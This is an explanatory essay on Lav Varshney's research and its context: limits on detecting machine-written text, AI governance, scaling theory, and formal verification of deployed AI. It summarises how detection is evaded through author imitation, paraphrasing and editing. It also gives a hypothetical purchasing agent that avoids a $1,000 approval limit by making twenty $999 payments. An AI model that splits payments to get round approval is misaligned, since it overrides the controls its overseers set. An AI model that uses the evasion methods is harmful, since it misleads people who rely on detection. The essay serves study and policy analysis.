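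Developers now train their models further after pretraining, to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts human writing, describes the prose of these tuned models less well. In mid-2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The detectors missed at most 1 per cent of AI passages written from a plain prompt, such as a request for a story about a lost dog. When the same AI models imitated a particular author after seeing five of that author's passages, the detectors missed 10 to 18 per cent, and 24 to 29 per cent in scientific writing. The models were the same in both tests, so their perplexity on ordinary text cannot explain the difference. How closely a model's output resembles human writing depends heavily on the instructions it receives.

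People can also edit what a program writes. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, worked out how much editing defeats every detector, using a model with dependent tokens and many different human writers. The amount depends on the word in context that the program overuses most, compared with the human writer it most resembles. If the program is r times as likely as that writer to use the word, an editor who can alter a share 1 − 1/r of the tokens (half of them when r is 2) can make the text indistinguishable from that writer's. With less editing, a suitable test becomes reliable as the text grows, but building it requires knowledge of the human writers and of the amount of editing, which is seldom available.

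### The dispute over whether detection is possible

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argued that reliable detection would become harder and harder. At any threshold, the share of machine text that a detector catches can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance, TV. Averaging over all thresholds gives

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2,

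where AUC measures, as it did for job applicants, how well the scores separate the two groups, here machine and human texts. If TV is 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68. To catch 90 per cent of machine texts with 1 per cent false alarms, TV must be at least 0.89.

The theorem is sound, but its pessimistic conclusion about detection also assumes that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text shrinks as language models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption with tests on small artificial languages and on GPT-2 models of increasing size. To make the GPT-2 estimate feasible, they had to collapse the vocabulary into five groups. They also found that rewording a machine-written passage with another program sharply reduced detection, usually with little loss of quality.

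Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that TV also depends on how much text the detector sees. If one sample has a TV of δ, the number of samples needed for a given AUC is of the order of

(1/δ²) × ln[1 ÷ (1 − AUC)].

For an AUC of 0.95, this comes to about 300 samples at δ = 0.1 and 30,000 at δ = 0.01, again ignoring constants. More samples are needed if they depend on one another. In one experiment, a simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages from the same source together. Rewording cut performance by about 15 per cent, but longer texts still improved detection.

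The two theorems are compatible, and the expression exp(−nD) already allowed for both arguments. Sadasivan and colleagues expected D to fall, while Chakraborty and colleagues pointed out that n can rise. The second argument works well for a social media company, which can collect hundreds of posts from a suspected bot, but it is little help to a teacher with only one essay.

### Detection in 2025 and 2026

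The pessimists have so far been wrong about long, unedited texts. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents from a collection averaging 751 words per document. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon each detected 97 per cent of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs. Detection was less reliable when an AI had rewritten or polished a person's draft. In a smaller sample of these texts, some of which had only very light edits, Gemini identified the AI prose in 79 per cent.

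Error rates can be much higher outside the benchmarks. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), an openly available Pangram model was set to a 1 per cent false alarm rate on benchmark text. Its false alarm rate on real web pages was 4.5 per cent in English and 28.5 per cent on bilingual pages, though the counting method somewhat overstates the rate. Good detectors can also give conflicting results. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero classified 118 of 1,000 articles differently. Pangram classified 108 of these as AI and GPTZero classified them as human.

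Short texts are even harder to detect, as the formula predicts. Janga and Zhan tested three openly available detectors with the false-alarm rate set at 5 per cent. The best of them, Binoculars, caught 59 per cent of machine texts at 200 tokens, 22 per cent at 50 and 11 per cent at 10. When they applied the threshold for 200-token texts to 10-token texts, the false-alarm rate rose to 29 per cent. False alarms on short texts also vary widely between detectors. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a detector called RADAR flagged 61 per cent of human texts at 50 words. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that Pangram made almost no false accusations on passages under 50 words, with a maximum of 2.5 per cent for restaurant reviews. They advise institutions to decide first how many false accusations they will tolerate, then compare how many machine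 texts each detector misses at that level.

If a school checked 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each, 100 of them written by AI, then at the rates for Binoculars it would flag 59 of the AI answers and 45 that students wrote themselves. With 10-token answers, it would flag about 11 AI answers and 45 student answers, so four out of five accused students would be innocent. With long documents and the rates Desai and colleagues found for Gemini, it would flag 97 of the 100 AI texts and probably accuse nobody falsely.

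Janga and Zhan recommend that nobody decide a case against a person on a short-text detector alone. They also propose that detectors give no verdict at text lengths where they catch too few machine texts to be useful. When they required a detector to catch at least 80 per cent of machine texts, all three gave no verdict at any length tested, up to 200 tokens.

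## 2019–2026: from limits to the governance of AI

Before they calculated how well anyone could detect machine-made text, Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019) asked in *Pretrained AI Models* who could control the models that write it. They looked at models that a large laboratory trains once, at great expense, and that other people then adapt. They drew on sociology and the history of technology instead of theorems, and concluded that self-regulation by the laboratories would be inadequate.

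### Why self-regulation falls short

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue any opening with several coherent sentences. It released only smaller versions at first, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text. Varshney and colleagues considered this a weak form of restraint. OpenAI had limited what it released but had not stopped its research, and a student with computing power from Google soon reported reproducing the model. They wrote that knowing something can be done often motivates people more than a detailed description of how to do it.

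They also blamed the way AI researchers compete. Much of the field tests its models on shared datasets and publishes the scores on leaderboards. On one of these, GLUE, humans had fallen to fourth place by August 2019, and a harder test called SuperGLUE was ready to replace it. Psychologists have found that people work hardest towards specific and difficult goals, but may neglect everything else. A leaderboard gives teams such a goal and shows them how their rivals are doing, which leaves them badly placed to decide when to stop. Varshney had earlier called this kind of effect "Holy Grail performativity". Performativity is the tendency of a theory, target or model to change the world it describes, and here an ideal changes what researchers work on.

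The evidence for this is indirect, drawn from the psychology of goals, the history of coding theory and earlier cases of scientists restraining their own dangerous research. Varshney and colleagues did not measure whether AI researchers take less care when competition is fiercer.

Even a careful laboratory loses control of a model after releasing it. Varshney and colleagues estimated that GPT-2 cost $250,000 to train and a smaller model, RoBERTa, $60,000, while adapting Google's BERT to a question-answering test cost about $3. Within a year of BERT's release, users had adapted it for clinical medicine, patent law and story writing. Someone had also used an image model, pix2pix, to build DeepNude, an app that produced fake nude pictures of women. Documentation released with a model helps only a little, because it describes the model before anyone adapted it and has no expiry date.

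### Models that make their predictions come true

A biased model can also make society more like its predictions. Varshney and colleagues called this Barnesian performativity, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, and used staff promotion as an example. A worker who expects her employer's model to pass her over has less reason to improve her skills, and the employer may spend less on training people whom the model rates poorly. When the employer retrains the model on the results, its low ratings of them look justified.

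Suppose two groups of workers are equally able, and 60 per cent of trained workers are later promoted, compared with 20 per cent of untrained workers. If a company trains 80 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second, their promotion rates will be 52 and 36 per cent. If the company then relies on a program that learned from these figures, and trains 90 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, the rates become 56 and 28 per cent. The gap grows from 16 to 28 percentage points, although the groups' abilities have not changed.

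The mechanism is well established in economic theory, but the essay does not estimate its strength in any real company. Applicants can also make a program's predictions worse if they learn which keywords it rewards and all use them.

Varshney and colleagues recommended that a broad range of affected people, not only developers, help set the rules. Developers and the users who adapt their models should share responsibility, supported by codes of conduct. Researchers should work out how a model's properties change when someone adapts it or combines it with another, as cryptographers can already do for some of their components. Regulators should keep monitoring models after release, as they do with medicines, because relying only on rules fixed in advance would be like navigating by dead reckoning, with no correction along the way. The essay offers these measures as possibilities and does not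 name an agency to enforce them.

A year later he made a more specific proposal about recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, films or products people see. In *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, Varshney (2020) noted that many ethical codes for AI demand respect for autonomy but none defines it precisely enough to measure. He suggested rating a system by averaging many users' scores on the Index of Autonomous Functioning. This existing psychological questionnaire measures how far people act in line with their own values, take an interest in their own experience, and resist control by others.

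He did not report testing the idea. The index measures a lasting trait, so it might miss the effect of a few weeks with a new app. A system could also influence people who still feel entirely free. Comparing users with similar people who don't use the system would help with the first problem, but not the second.

### Regulating resources when capabilities are the worry

Varshney was working at the White House when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Officials there worried about capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone build a weapon, but a government can directly control only resources such as computing power and data. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to past training runs, gave them some numbers to use, but Varshney recalled that the officials had no theory of how resources turn into capabilities.

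President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In an interview with *Issues in Science and Technology*, "Lav Varshney Connects AI Research, Executive Policy, and Public Service," Varshney said he had contributed "quite significantly" to certain sections of the order but was "only one small piece" of the work. He did not say which sections, so there is no basis for crediting him with the computing threshold.

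In a talk posted on OpenAI's forum in July 2026, Varshney argues that regulators could use limit theorems to identify which resources are worth controlling, and that the theorems would provide an absolute scale for comparing countries. American intelligence agencies cannot collect directly on American companies, so officials may find it hard to say who is ahead. If they knew that a foreign system was close to the best possible performance, they could conclude that no rival was far ahead of it. A limit that holds for every design also applies to designs nobody has invented yet, which is useful when the future technology is deeply uncertain.

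### From model size to skills

Nayak and Varshney (2024) tried to supply the missing theory in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*. In their account, a language model learns concepts from texts, and the number of concepts it can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, N. It learns a concept from a text when it has already learned every other concept in that text.

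Suppose one text involves concept A, a second involves A and B, and a third involves B and C. The model can learn A from the first text, use A to learn B from the second, and then use B to learn C from the third. If the texts instead paired A with B, B with C, and A with C, the model would learn nothing, because every text would contain two unknowns. Some error-correcting codes recover missing symbols step by step, in the same way as the first example, so Nayak and Varshney could use formulas from coding theory.

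Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND operations, so a fixed computing budget forces a choice between a larger model and more text. If N grows faster than D, most concepts are eventually missing from the training text. If D grows faster, the model soon learns nearly all it can hold, and a larger one would have learned more. Nayak and Varshney proved that, in their mathematical model, N and D must grow in proportion. With 100 times the computing budget, a developer should use ten times the parameters and ten times the text. Researchers at DeepMind had found this rule by experiment in 2022, and it is named after their model, Chinchilla.

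Concepts then combine into skills. Two skills become linked if the training texts bring them together often enough, and the model can combine any skills that a chain of links connects. When skills have fewer than one link each on average, the network consists of small fragments. Above one link, a giant cluster forms. The share of skills in it, γ, satisfies

γ = 1 − exp(−kγ),

where k is the average number of links. A task that needs m skills succeeds with probability at least γ^m. For five skills, this guaranteed minimum is zero at k = 1, about 7 per cent at 1.5, 32 per cent at 2 and 74 per cent at 3. A moderate increase in links can therefore produce an ability that seemed absent before, which AI researchers call emergence.

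Advanced skills depend on simpler ones and need more links, so they appear later. In one of Nayak and Varshney's examples, 40 per cent of the tasks require skills around level 20 out of 100, another 40 per cent around level 60, and the rest around level 95. As the model grows, its performance rises, stalls until the model can learn the next group of skills, and then rises again. A regulator who sees a plateau should therefore not assume that progress is over.

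This work gives the best way to divide a training budget in a simplified picture of learning, along with some thresholds. It sets no ceiling on what AI can do, so it is more modest than Varshney's description of it in the talk as establishing fundamental limits on large language models. For their comparison with Chinchilla, Nayak and Varshney chose values of 200,000 parameters per concept and 800,000 tokens per text, about the length of *War and Peace*, and also chose how many encounters each level of skill requires. The proof that N and D should grow together does not depend on these numbers, but a regulator would need them to work out how much computing power will produce a dangerous skill, and the paper does not measure them.

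### Capabilities that resources did not predict

Even if somebody measured the numbers, they would soon be out of date. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for the same performance to a twelfth, and better model designs cut it to a little over a quarter. A limit on computing power set in 2019 would have permitted much more capable models by 2025. Nayak and Varshney recognised that data quality and model design would affect their network of concepts, but left both for future work.

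Capabilities can also improve after pretraining, the first stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) was about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by models trained to reason.

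In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. The loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

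These figures show loss by release date, so they cannot by themselves prove that the relationship between loss and computing power has changed. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggested in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a stock of unused computing capacity almost at once. A theory linking resources to loss could still hold under that explanation, but a regulator who had extrapolated the old trend would still have been surprised.

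### When a limit becomes a target

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the figures and proposed that developers adopt perplexity as a common safety measure. The detection rate in Varshney's 2020 analysis had depended on the same quantity. Each laboratory would promise not to cross agreed limits until it had made enough progress in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, replied with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but pointed out that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. A limit on pretraining would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, as Lorica reports.

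This is self-regulation based on a shared number, and the 2019 essay gives reasons for caution. A laboratory that can see its rivals' perplexities may try to achieve lower ones. Pachocki accepted that publication shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

Varshney's own programme faces the same difficulty. In 2019, Varshney and colleagues named limit theorems among the ideals that motivate researchers. They quoted the engineer William Pierce, who wrote of coding theorists that without such theorems "it is doubtful that they would have tried so hard and so well". In the 2026 talk, Varshney presented this as an advantage, because limits encourage people to work harder to reach them. He even recommended using theories to make the world more like what they describe, but did not return to his earlier warning.

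The two views are compatible if the effect of working towards a limit depends on which limit it is. Work towards Shannon's limit improved communication, but work towards a limit on AI capability could produce dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them. A theorem about the minimum resources needed to monitor an AI system would encourage safer work than one about how capable the system could become. Governments would need to consider this difference when they fund such theory.

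### Can transformers take ideas apart and recombine them?

Varshney does not think larger language models are the only route to general intelligence. He worked on a RAND Corporation report, *Charting Multiple Courses to Artificial General Intelligence*, which argues for pursuing several. According to the think tank AEI, one of the report's objections to relying on ever larger models is that they can be confident when they are wrong.

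In the talk he added a mathematical conjecture that general intelligence requires the ability to break tasks and ideas into parts and recombine them into something new. He almost certainly called this ability "bialgebraic" (the automatic transcript has "bioalgebraic"), after a mathematical structure with one operation for combining things and another for splitting them. He said a system with this ability would tend to be good at many tasks if it was good at one, as people are in intelligence tests, while today's models are much more uneven. In his view the human brain's network supports this ability, but a plain transformer, the basic design behind most language models, does not.

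He does not seem to have published a precise statement of the conjecture or a proof, which makes it hard to test. He also has a commercial interest in an alternative, information lattice learning, which he developed with Haizi Yu and James Evans. The method breaks data down into patterns and builds them up again, and Kocree, the company he runs with Yu, uses it to make music.

Some theoretical work supports him. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) proves, under a standard assumption about computation, that a transformer cannot fully learn certain rules for nested structures. It may apply such a rule correctly up to some depth, but must fail on infinitely many deeper cases. But people also lose track of deeply nested sentences, so this does not show that transformers fall short of human intelligence. By contrast, *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never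 Seen* (2026) describes a two-layer transformer that, in 47 of 60 runs, recovered a rule withheld from its training examples. Several standard methods that rely on similarity to known examples scored zero.

The mathematics of late 2026 is harder to reconcile with the conjecture. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results found by AI. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a certificate from the proof checker Lean, although Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, found much of the text unclear when it came out. In November Anthropic's AI proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, and both companies then proved an algebraic analogue of P≠NP, as Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

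A long proof divides a problem into smaller claims and combines them, often in a way nobody has tried before. Systems that find such proofs have much of the ability that Varshney had in mind, at least in mathematics. But outsiders do not know the full design of these systems, which may include search, proof-checking software or many models working together. If a plain transformer found the proofs alone, the conjecture is wrong or needs a much narrower definition of recombination. If it needed these additions, the conjecture could still be true but would be of little use for forecasting, since developers already know how to add them.

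### Certificates for deployed AI

Varshney ended his talk by proposing that deployed AI systems should need formal verification certificates. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Developers could choose how to obtain the proof, just as the eighteenth-century Longitude Prize let a clockmaker succeed where people had expected an astronomer. They might verify a neural network directly, which is still an open problem at large scale, or use a more transparent method such as information lattice learning. They could also use containment, in which verified software between an AI agent and the outside world restricts what the agent can do.

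Such a proof covers every case within its assumptions, including cases that no tester would have thought of. But it guarantees only the properties written in the specification. Suppose a company proves that its purchasing agent can never make a payment above $1,000 without approval. The agent could still spend $19,980 without approval by making 20 payments of $999. The company can add a daily limit once it notices this gap.

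This problem arises even in mathematics. Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that someone may translate a theorem incorrectly into the language of a proof checker, which then verifies a different theorem. In software, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pre-QED* that the main difficulty has moved from how to prove something to what to prove. They want proofs to cover every program that uses a piece of software according to its rules, and they have AI agents extract those rules from the code and its documentation.

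Hiring, housing and child protection have no such documentation. An employer might prove that its ranking program ignores applicants' names, but not that the program ranks the best future colleagues first, because nobody has formally defined a good colleague. Relying on a certificate could therefore repeat the mistake Varshney complained of in 2016, with a proof in place of an accuracy score.

The 2019 essay also suggests that each certificate should apply to the system actually in use and be reviewed regularly. A proof about the original model may no longer hold after users adapt it, and a specification written in advance can become inadequate when people change their behaviour in response to the system.

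Illinois has taken a different approach with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit cannot provide the certainty of a proof, and the requirement does not cover a small company that adapts someone else's model. But an auditor who sees the 20 payments of $999 can ask about them, even if nobody had thought to forbid them.
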